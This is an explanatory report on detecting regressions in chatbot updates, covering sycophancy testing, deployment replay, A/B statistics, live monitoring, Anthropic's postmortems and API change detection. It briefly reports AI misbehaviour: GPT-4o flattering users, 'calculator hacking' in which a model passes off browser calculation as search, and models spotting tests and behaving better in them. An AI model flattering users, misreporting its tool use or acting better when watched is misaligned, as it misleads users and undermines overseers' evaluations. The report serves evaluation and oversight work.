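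Accounts differ on what testers noticed in April 2025. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for tone found the new version, which staff called HH, too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. According to Khaleej Times, which reprinted that investigation, HH had already beaten several other candidates in A/B tests when the team began its "vibe check". If testers write down their objections, with examples, before anyone sees the A/B results, managers will find it harder to explain the objections away.

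Before the public launch, Meta tested new versions more systematically by having annotators chat with a character and, at each turn, choose between an answer from the old version and one from the new. A random draw decided which answer stayed in the conversation, so neither version benefited from a history of its own answers. Annotators preferred each new version between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while Meta's reward model scored it higher between 53.6% and 57.6% of the time. The reward model correctly predicted the direction of change but overestimated its size.

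### Replaying recent conversations

In a replay, the developer checks how a candidate model would have answered real users, without sending them its answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this. OpenAI picks random messages from recent conversations and has the candidate write the next answer, given the conversation up to that message. An AI grader then checks the new answers for known faults, and an automated audit looks for new ones.

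To protect privacy, OpenAI uses only conversations from people who allow it to train on their data, and software removes account identifiers and other identifying details before the analysis. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues list further exclusions: temporary chats, traffic from business customers and outside developers, and conversations with attached files. These gaps could hide a regression. If most tenants attach their lease when they ask about a deposit, a replay that excludes conversations with attachments will contain few of their questions.

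OpenAI's replays measure how often a model misbehaves. To find out whether a new model's answers are less useful, a developer can compare them with the current model's answers to the same messages. Regenerating the current model's answers is better than reusing the logged ones, because differences in search results or system prompts could otherwise look like differences between the models. OpenAI compares replays of both models when it forecasts misbehaviour.

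Suppose the developer replays 10,000 messages through the old and new models, and graders mark each answer as satisfactory or not. Of these messages, 100 are about tenancy. If the two models succeed or fail independently, only the old model will answer satisfactorily on about 48 of the tenancy messages, and only the new one on about 8. If both models get the same mark on every other message, the fault is obvious. In practice, answers vary from one attempt to the next. If this variation adds 300 messages to each count, the totals become 348 and 308, a difference that could easily be chance.

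The developer can still find the fault by sorting the 656 pairs by subject and reading them. Tenancy will stand out, because the old model did better on 48 pairs and the new one on 8, and reading those answers will show what is wrong. The developer can skip the 9,344 pairs on which the models did equally well.

Grading should be blind, meaning that graders don't know which model wrote which answer, and the answers should appear in random order. Blinding matters most when people already have opinions about the models. After GPT‑5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was stiff and robotic. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations, compared the two models in a double-blind study with 490 paid evaluators and 850 live conversations. The study took 750 hours, nearly an hour per conversation, so most developers will use an AI grader for most of a replay and reserve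 human graders for the pairs of answers that differ.

It also helps to have several people judge each pair of answers, because noise in single judgments can hide a real difference, as it did at Meta, where three annotators judged the same pairs. Measured against one annotator's choices, training appeared to barely improve a reward model, from 59.0% to at most 60.2% correct. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it improved from 66.8% to about 71%.

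Developers also need to check AI graders against people. When OpenAI compared its grader of factual errors with human reviewers, the two agreed on 75% of claims. Staff who read the disagreements found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the reviewers did.

Some replays use only conversations that went wrong, such as those that users flagged for factual errors. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for that August's ChatGPT update, reports that the new GPT‑5.6 Sol model's error rate on such conversations was roughly 60% lower than GPT‑5.5 Instant's. This comparison is fair only if the developer also runs the old model again. A model that gets each hard question wrong half the time will get about half of its past failures right on a second attempt.

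### How well replay predicts behaviour

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from replay with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT‑5 to GPT‑5.4. For GPT‑5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 unwanted behaviours, such as lying about tools, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Across all models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

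For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. Replay was closer to the true rate than an assumption of no change for only 11 of GPT‑5.4's 20 behaviours, and it was no more accurate on average. But developers most need to know about behaviours that change substantially, and replay was closer for 8 of the 11 that did.

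The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT‑5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, and estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold if the software had copied the product perfectly. Replay was better at detecting the behaviour than at predicting how often it occurred. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT‑5.1, and an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release.

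Models can often recognise artificial tests and may behave better in them. When asked whether conversations came from a test, GPT‑5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conventional test items as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

A replay cannot show how a user would have reacted to the new model's answer. It may also understate changes in tone, because the earlier answers in each conversation come from the old model and the new model may imitate them. Replays can also miss rare faults, and OpenAI does not expect its own to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

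Tools make replay even harder, because search results or files may have changed since the original conversation, and an untested model could do damage if it acted on live systems. For coding agents, OpenAI used another model to simulate the tools. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections.

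A developer with no traffic of its own can use public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT models. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent data. The old conversations were much less useful for behaviours tied to tools and long tasks, and 3% of the sample consisted of a single greeting.

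### Volunteers

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches. Volunteers can use a candidate model for their own purposes for days and describe what bothers them, which a replay doesn't allow. Suppose 5,000 volunteers have 20 conversations each, 1,000 of those 100,000 conversations are about tenancy, and 2% of dissatisfied users write to the developer. The evasive candidate would produce about 12 complaints about tenancy, compared with about four for the old model. Someone who reads all the comments might well spot the pattern.

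A trial with volunteers is a good way to find problems but a poor way to measure them. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, who may ask about landlords less often than other users do and may forgive faults in a model they were keen to try. They also know the model is new, and there is no randomly chosen group on the old model to compare them with.

### Meta's A/B tests

An A/B test provides the missing comparison. Meta typically gives a new version of its character chatbots to a random 10% of users and compares them for a week with another 10% who keep the current version. Nie and colleagues measure breadth by calculating the share of periods, such as days, in which each user was active, and averaging it over all users. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the chatbot at least once. For both measures, Meta reports the percentage change:

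lift = 100 × (average with new version / average with current version − 1)

Both averages in this ratio are uncertain. Meta therefore uses Fieller's method, which keeps every ratio R that is compatible with the data. If the averages are a and b, with standard errors s_a and s_b, the 95% interval contains each R for which:

(a − R·b)² ≤ 1.96² · (s_a² + R²·s_b²)

Suppose users send an average of 22 messages with the new version and 20 with the current one, each with a standard error of 1. The lift is 10%, and the interval runs from −3.6% to +25.7%, so the new version may be no better. The interval extends further above 10% than below it because subtracting one message from the current version's average raises the ratio more than adding one lowers it. With millions of users, the standard errors are very small and the interval is almost symmetric, so the method matters most in small tests, such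 as those Meta ran before its launch.

Depth can mislead even when the statistics are correct. Suppose half of 100 users send 2 messages a week and half send 20, for a depth of 11 messages per user. If a new version drives away 25 of the light users and changes nothing else, depth rises 27%, to 14. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but the users who remain active no longer are. Breadth would fall in this case, which is a good reason to report both.

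### How a large fault disappears in an average

In an A/B test of the evasive candidate, satisfaction falls by 40 points in 1% of conversations, so the overall average falls by only 0.4 points, from 80% to 79.6%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of conversations needed with each version:

n = 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average satisfaction rate and d is the difference the test should detect. The 16 gives the test 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, so it will detect a real difference of size d four times out of five.

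| Conversations compared | Old version | New version | Needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 79.6% | About 160,000 |
| Tenancy only | 80% | 40% | About 24 |

With 10,000 conversations per version, comparing all of them would detect the fault only about one time in nine. But about 100 of each version's conversations would be about tenancy, four times as many as a comparison of tenancy conversations alone requires.

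These figures assume that the developer knows whether each user was satisfied. If only 2% of conversations receive a rating, the overall comparison needs about 8 million conversations per version. It needs even more if many conversations come from the same people, since one person's conversations tend to be similar.

Testing with more users will not reveal the harm to tenants if the update also improves other answers. If satisfaction rises by half a point in the other 99% of conversations, the overall average still rises by about 0.1 points. A larger test will only make the developer more confident that the update raises average satisfaction.

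The developer can look for such faults by sorting conversations by subject and comparing the versions on each. With 100 subjects and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone will make about five appear to have changed. Lowering the threshold to 0.05% prevents most of these false alarms. This also raises the 16 in the formula to about 37, so the tenancy comparison needs about 56 conversations instead of 24, still a tiny fraction of 160,000. The developer should sort conversations by the user's first message, because the model cannot have influenced it.

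### Limits that a new version may not breach

Developers can also set guardrail measures, which are limits that a new version must stay within however well it does otherwise. For example, a company might decide before a test that false refusals must not rise by more than 0.2 percentage points. Meta's 65% ceiling on reward-model win rates serves a similar purpose.

A guardrail offers little protection if the developer treats "no significant difference" as a pass. Suppose the current model falsely refuses 1% of harmless requests, and the developer grades 5,000 answers from each version. If the new version's measured rate is 0.1 points higher, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 points lower to 0.5 points higher. That difference is not significant, but false refusals may have risen by almost half. A stricter rule would pass the new version only if the whole interval lies below the largest increase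 the developer will accept. The developer would then need about 40,000 graded answers per version to have an 80% chance of passing a model that is no worse than the old one.

OpenAI's August 2026 card describes GPT‑5.6 Sol as comparable to the previous chat model on extremism, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant. The score fell from 0.943 to 0.906, so the failure rate rose from 5.7% to 9.4%. These scores would fit a test of 53 prompts, with failures rising from three to five. A test that small can't show whether the model got worse.

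The more guardrails a developer checks, the more likely it is that at least one will fail by chance. If a developer checks 20 independent measures at the 5% level and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Stricter thresholds reduce these false alarms but make real faults easier to miss. They make sense when a company is looking for proof of success, for which it should name one main measure in advance. For possible harms, it makes more sense to accept some false alarms and read the conversations behind them.

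OpenAI took this approach in its replay of GPT‑5.6 Sol. It used a lenient 10% significance threshold and didn't correct for the number of categories. With about ten categories, one could be expected to meet that threshold by chance. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that poor responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It judged the absolute rate of sexual content low enough to release the model.

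### After the first week

People often use a product more just after it changes because they are curious. Suppose a new version permanently reduces use by 1%, but curiosity adds 10% on the first day and half as much on each day after that. A seven-day test will show an average increase of about 1.8%, but in the second week use will be about 1% lower than with the old version. The opposite can also happen when people dislike an unfamiliar tone at first and later get used to it.

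To check for novelty effects, a developer can plot the difference between the groups by the number of days since each person first saw the new version. It can also analyze new users separately. They have no old version to compare with the new one, so a lift that appears only among existing users is probably temporary.

Detecting slower effects requires a holdout group, a small random set of users who keep an older version for months while everyone else receives updates. The main group is so large that almost all the uncertainty comes from the holdout, which needs about 8p(1 − p)/d² people to detect a change of d in a rate p. For a change of one percentage point in a 60% retention rate, that is about 19,000 people. A holdout could also have helped Meta's researchers, who say that the growth in engagement across versions was not entirely due to the models, but who could not separate the causes.

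Holdouts are awkward for chatbots because the company must keep an old model running and should still give the people using it safety fixes. Better retention also does not prove that users are better off, so a few weeks after a conversation, the company should ask users of both models whether the advice worked.

### When the numbers and the testers disagree

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in April 2025 was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. The test results may have been accurate. Users probably did like the new model, but possibly because it flattered them.

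Before relying on an A/B result to overrule testers who think an update is sycophantic, a developer should ask whether the result would have been different if the testers were right. Suppose managers think there is an even chance that the update is sycophantic. If ratings would rise 90% of the time for a sycophantic update and 80% of the time for a real improvement, a rise in ratings increases the probability of sycophancy slightly, from 50% to 53%, so it gives no reason to dismiss the testers.

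A better response is to turn the objection into something graders can count. If testers say that a model agrees too readily, the developer can replay messages in which users present their own plans, and have blind graders count the answers that endorse a bad plan. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, the developer needs about 200 messages per version by the formula, which a small team could grade in a few days. Testers can be wrong, since some objections are matters of taste. If the graders find no difference, the developer can go ahead with a small trial. Until then it should wait, because a few days' delay does little harm compared with giving a bad model to hundreds of millions of people.

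### Did OpenAI carry out its reforms?

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. The table compares this promise and OpenAI's others with later evidence.

| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Done for GPT‑5, offline and in early A/B tests |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | New tests of emotional reliance, simulated conversations about mental health, and replay |
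| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | Done for the August 2026 chat update |
| Add an opt-in trial in some cases | Unclear, since OpenAI did not say which launches would have one |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Hard for outsiders to judge |
| Block launches over behaviour | Partly visible |

The new tests are the best documented change. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update and created new evaluation sets for it. For the August 2026 update, OpenAI published an announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and a system card that disclosed regressions. One reform of replay is incomplete because OpenAI changed its method so much between GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.6 that it could not fairly check its GPT‑5.5 forecasts against what happened.

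Outsiders seldom learn when a company blocks a launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model, but that evaluation is meant to prevent dangerous actions, not flattery or blandness.

The August 2026 update was a harder case. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad answers about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT‑5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's policies, a statistically significant increase from 3.3% for the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers in its online experiment, so it released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

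Both results could be correct, because few real users behave like the simulated ones. The online experiment could also have been too small. If one conversation in 1,000 was about self-harm, and bad answers in those conversations rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, OpenAI would have needed to grade about 240,000 conversations of all kinds per version to detect the rise, or about 230 conversations about self-harm. It did not say how many it graded. The model still did better on the simulated test than the May 2026 version, which broke the rules in 14.8% of its messages. But OpenAI had promised to block launches because of such indirect measurements even when live tests looked good, and here it based its decision on the live test.

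## How can a change for the worse be found and explained after release?

OpenAI has promised to keep monitoring GPT‑5.6 Sol, but how much that helps depends on how good the monitoring is. Companies also need to monitor chatbots whose models have not changed, because answers can get worse weeks after a successful launch if an engineer shortens the chatbot's instructions, retunes a filter or moves traffic to different servers.

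### Watching the live chatbot

As in an A/B test, an overall average can hide a large fault in one subject, so the developer needs refusal rates for each topic and language. Suppose an engineer updates a safety classifier, and the chatbot's refusal rate for Polish-language questions about medicines rises from 2% to 20%. If people ask 1,000 of these questions a day, daily refusals rise from about 20 to about 200. Chance alone would usually change the original 20 by only four or five.

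The program that labels the requests and recognises the refusals will make mistakes, but a steady error rate does little harm when comparing yesterday's figure with today's, because it affects both equally. A developer who replaces the program should relabel some older conversations with the new one, or the replacement could be mistaken for a change in the chatbot.

Refusal counts miss answers that have become vague. To catch those, the developer can also measure how often users reword and resend a request. People do this for many reasons, including wanting a second version of something they liked, so a sudden rise in the rate is more informative than the rate itself.

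The developer can also send the live chatbot the same few hundred prompts every day. Because the prompts stay the same, users cannot be the cause of any change in the answers. The prompts should go through the same app, filters and servers as users' prompts, because sending them straight to a test server would bypass any faults there.

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. A language model can group the complaints by symptom, and the developer can then check each group for a shared language, app version or starting date. Twenty complaints about forgetfulness are easy to overlook among thousands of others, but if all twenty users had just returned to an old conversation, an engineer would know to check what happens when a conversation is resumed.

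### Alarms for sudden and slow changes

A simple alarm goes off when a day's rate is more than three standard deviations above normal. It catches large jumps quickly but can miss a small, lasting rise for weeks. For small rises, the developer can use a running total called a CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + z − 0.5)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which today's rate exceeds its normal level. While the rate is normal, z averages zero, so the total tends to fall back to zero. If the rate rises permanently by one standard deviation, the total grows by about 0.5 a day. The table shows how long each alarm takes on average, with the running total's alarm set to go off when the total passes 5.

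| Lasting rise in the rate | Single-day alarm | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 44 days | 10 days |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.2 days | 2 days |

It makes sense to use both alarms. For a single rate, either alarm would go off by mistake only once every two or three years. But a developer who tracks 100 topics in 20 languages has 2,000 rates, so the single-day alarm alone would produce nearly three false alarms a day, which someone can check by reading a few conversations from each.

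Developers should set the normal level using data from a fixed period before the change. If they compare each week only with the week before, a slow decline may never trigger an alarm, because each bad week becomes the standard for the next.

### Has the chatbot changed, or have its users?

A chatbot's refusal rate can rise because more people ask about subjects on which it often refuses. In the table, the overall rate rises by the same amount for two different reasons.

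| | Questions about medicines | Refused, medicines | Refused, other subjects | Refused overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| More people ask about medicines | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1.8% |
| The chatbot refuses more often | 10% | 9% | 1% | 1.8% |

To separate the two, the developer can combine the new refusal rates with the old mix of subjects:

adjusted rate = sum over subjects of (old share × new refusal rate)

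In the second row this gives 1.4%, so the chatbot has not changed. In the third it gives 1.8%, so it probably has.

The adjustment works only if the questions within each subject stay similar. If a new group of users starts asking how to get round prescription limits, refusals about medicines will rise even though the chatbot treats every question as before. Replaying last month's messages through the current system, or running the fixed prompts, would show that its behaviour had not changed.

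Users may also leave because of the fault. If half the people who ask about medicines give up after a week of refusals, the overall refusal rate will fall even though the chatbot is still broken. So the developer should also track how many people ask about each subject.

### Changing one thing at a time

After learning that the chatbot has changed, the developer has to find out which part of the system caused the change. A classifier may block or redirect a user's message, a router chooses a model and a group of servers, and the system prompt adds instructions. The servers then run the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

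To find the cause, the developer can collect 200 requests that recently went wrong and confirm that the live system still handles them badly. It then changes one part at a time, keeps everything else the same, and runs the requests again.

| Suspected cause | Test |
|---|---|
| New weights | Load the previous model |
| System prompt | Restore the old prompt, then remove new lines one by one |
| Routing | Send the requests directly to the intended model and servers |
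| Safety classifier | Switch it off in a closed test system |
| Serving fault | Run the same weights on different hardware or older serving software |

In the Polish example, restoring the old system prompt would leave refusals at 20%, while switching off the classifier would bring them back to about 2%. The developer should run each request several times, since answers vary even when nothing has changed.

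Sometimes two changes do harm only in combination. A developer who adds each change alone to the old, working system will find nothing wrong, but removing either one from the broken system will fix the problem. If each change is enough to cause the fault by itself, removing only one won't fix the broken system, but adding either to the old system will reproduce the fault. A thorough search therefore needs to test both adding changes to the old system and removing them from the broken one.

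Restoring the whole previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is usually the fastest way to protect users, but it reverses every change at once and so doesn't show which one caused the problem.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse although nobody had changed the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in how the company ran them.

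The first began on 5 August, when the system started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

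The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors in code. The third arose around the same date, when a code change exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's TPU chips. The bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from the candidates. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on.

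A rough calculation shows why the first fault was hard to see. Suppose correctly routed requests succeed 80% of the time and misrouted ones 60%. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and the developer would need to grade about a million answers from each period, before and after, to detect this reliably. When 16% are misrouted, the rate falls by 3.2 points, and about 2,600 answers from each period would be enough. If the developer had recorded which servers produced each answer, comparing about 84 correctly routed answers with 84 misrouted ones would have been enough from the first day.

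Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation until later that month. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

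If the same model works well on one cloud platform and badly on another, its weights are unlikely to be the cause of the problem. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults did not affect third-party platforms.

Some of the diagnoses have stronger evidence than others. Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, which may never have had it, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

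Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Those continuous evaluations matter more for faults like the misrouting, because even a better test would have missed it if run on a correctly configured server.

### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

The following spring, users again said Claude had become worse. This time, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic blamed three changes to products built around the models.

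| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Claude wrote worse code |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one general decline. They did not affect Anthropic's API, the interface through which developers use the models in their own software, so someone who tested the same models there would have found nothing wrong.

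Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Longer reasoning usually improves answers, but at high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort made the answers slightly worse but much faster. Users disliked this tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change. Yet most of them had kept the medium setting, even after Anthropic made the option to change it more prominent. If Anthropic had looked only at which setting people used, it would have concluded that they were content.

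The second change was a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one hid it in most sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets.

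The third change was an instruction to Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction. A single low score among many could be chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely. The engineers needed the broader evaluations because removing a harmful line improves a score only if the evaluation measures that harm.

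### What complaints and app ratings are worth

Users were right in both cases, and they noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. Willison (2026) concluded that many complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems". However, companies publish detailed explanations mainly when they find a fault, so these cases do not show how often a wave of complaints is justified.

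Even a careful complaint can be wrong about the cause or the date. In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, reported that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. She had analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 sessions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She blamed updates from February, but the first cause Anthropic identified began on 4 March. Anthropic may have missed an earlier problem, or Laurenzo's work may have changed. She may also have been reacting to Opus 4.6 itself, which was added to Claude Code in February.

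Specific complaints are the most useful. A single screenshot of Thai text in an English answer is strong evidence of a fault, because a working chatbot almost never produces it. "Claude feels less clever this week" is weak evidence on its own, since some users think so every week. The developer has to count such messages and compare the count with the number of users. If complaints and users both rise by half, the complaint rate has not changed.

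The number of complaints also depends on publicity. Fortune (2026) reports that some heavy users of Claude Code cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that the company's weeks of silence encouraged speculation. Once a complaint is in the news, people who would have blamed themselves for a real fault may report it, but others may blame the model for ordinary mistakes. Reports from before the publicity are therefore easier to interpret.

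App-store ratings are even weaker evidence, because they combine opinions of the answers with opinions of the price, the design and recent outages. A lifetime average also changes slowly. If an app has a million ratings averaging 4.80 stars, another thousand one-star ratings will lower the average only to 4.796. The number of new one-star ratings each day would reveal a problem sooner, but someone would still have to read the reviews to identify it.

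### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Outsiders can look for changes by asking a chatbot the same questions on different dates, though they cannot see the company's logs or switch off its classifiers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 with their June versions. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated.

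| GPT-4's answers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly said whether a number was prime | 84% | 51% |
| Answered a sensitive question directly | 21% | 5% |
| Gave an opinion in a survey | 98% | 22% |
| Wrote code that ran without editing | 52% | 10% |

The researchers chose 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 was not supposed to answer directly, such as a request for illegal ways to make money. The June version answered fewer of them, which was an improvement by that standard and does not show that the model had become over-cautious. When the researchers used a well-known jailbreak, it directly answered 31% of the questions, down from 78%. But its refusals had become less helpful, often giving a short apology instead of a paragraph of explanation. The survey result is better evidence of new caution, since most of the survey questions came from ordinary opinion polls.

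The code result was mostly due to formatting. The June version put markers around its code that display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running as a program. When Chen and colleagues removed the markers, they found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% in the earlier version to 70% in June. The markers would still have broken software that ran GPT-4's code automatically.

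In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the first version of the study. They distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Companies often change behaviour through fine-tuning, they argued, and such a change need not mean that the model has lost an ability. The original mathematics test contained only prime numbers, so a model could get full marks by always guessing "prime". When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that neither version could do the task, because the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

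The researchers then added 500 composite numbers to their own test, and the 84% and 51% come from this revised version. The results confirm the criticism that the June model called nearly everything composite. The March model scored higher, with about 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites correct, but many of the new composites were easy. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors, while the revised test drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Calling every even number and every multiple of five composite, and everything else prime, would also have scored about 84%, so the March model's score does not show whether it did more than this.

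Narayanan and Kapoor took users' frustration seriously. A prompt that stops working is a real loss to the person who relied on it, even if a different prompt would still work. They also mentioned the theory that people notice more of a chatbot's limits the longer they use it, so complaints could grow even if the model hasn't changed. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

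The study ran each version twice to find out how much of the change was random, and this precaution is still useful. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its survey answers between March and June, but only 3% to 7% of answers differed between two runs of the same version. Most of the 27% was therefore a real change.

### Comparing samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a way to detect changes without deciding which answers are correct. A tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to the API being checked, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. For a private model such as GPT or Claude, an outsider can use earlier answers from the same API as the trusted set.

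Their best test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same word fragment or character. The difference between the two sets is then:

average matches within the trusted set + average matches within the API set − 2 × average matches between the sets

Suppose each answer is 50 fragments long. On average, two trusted answers match in 12 positions, two API answers match in 14, and a trusted answer and an API answer match in 10. The difference is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6, but it would be close to zero if both sets came from the same model. To check whether the 6 could be due to chance, a program mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the difference. It repeats this 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits give 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

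With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically detected altered models 77% of the time. The alterations included hidden watermarks and quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. When a model had been fine-tuned on programming examples, the test also detected the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles, so a narrow update can affect answers on unrelated subjects.

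In the summer of 2024 the researchers checked 31 services through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each. They flagged 11 services as different from the models Meta had published. Some differed from the original about as much as a different model would. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every check. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say none of the companies saw the work before publication.

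A model can change without getting worse. On programming problems, which a computer can mark, the size of the change explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy shifted. A company can trigger the same alarm by fixing a fault as by introducing one.

The rank-based uniformity test, a 2025 method, needs only one answer from the API for each prompt. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the tester generates about 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the API's answer among them by the probability the trusted copy assigns to each answer's words. If the API is running the same model, its answers over many prompts should be equally likely to land at any rank. The test requires a copy of the model, so it works for Llama but not for a private model.

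### Checking every hour

Repeating a comparison every hour has become much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one word fragment in reply, and record the probabilities the model gave to the most likely fragments. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages over 24 hours. Fine-tuning or quantisation affects almost all of a model's weights, so even this short prompt usually reveals the change. The researchers estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

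Researchers followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, all but three of them in models whose weights are public. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of these, Nebius, added that it made changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. In at least one case, only the text of the fragments changed and the probabilities stayed the same, so the change was probably superficial.

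Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text. It looks for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. At the least random setting, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A very small change in the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time. In 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in eight of 53 services. A public record confirmed that, in one case, Together AI had started redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

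*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the meanings of the answers with those from a fixed baseline. It adds up the evidence over time, much as a CUSUM does. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, new serving software and quantisation at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in randomness. When it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a breakdown.

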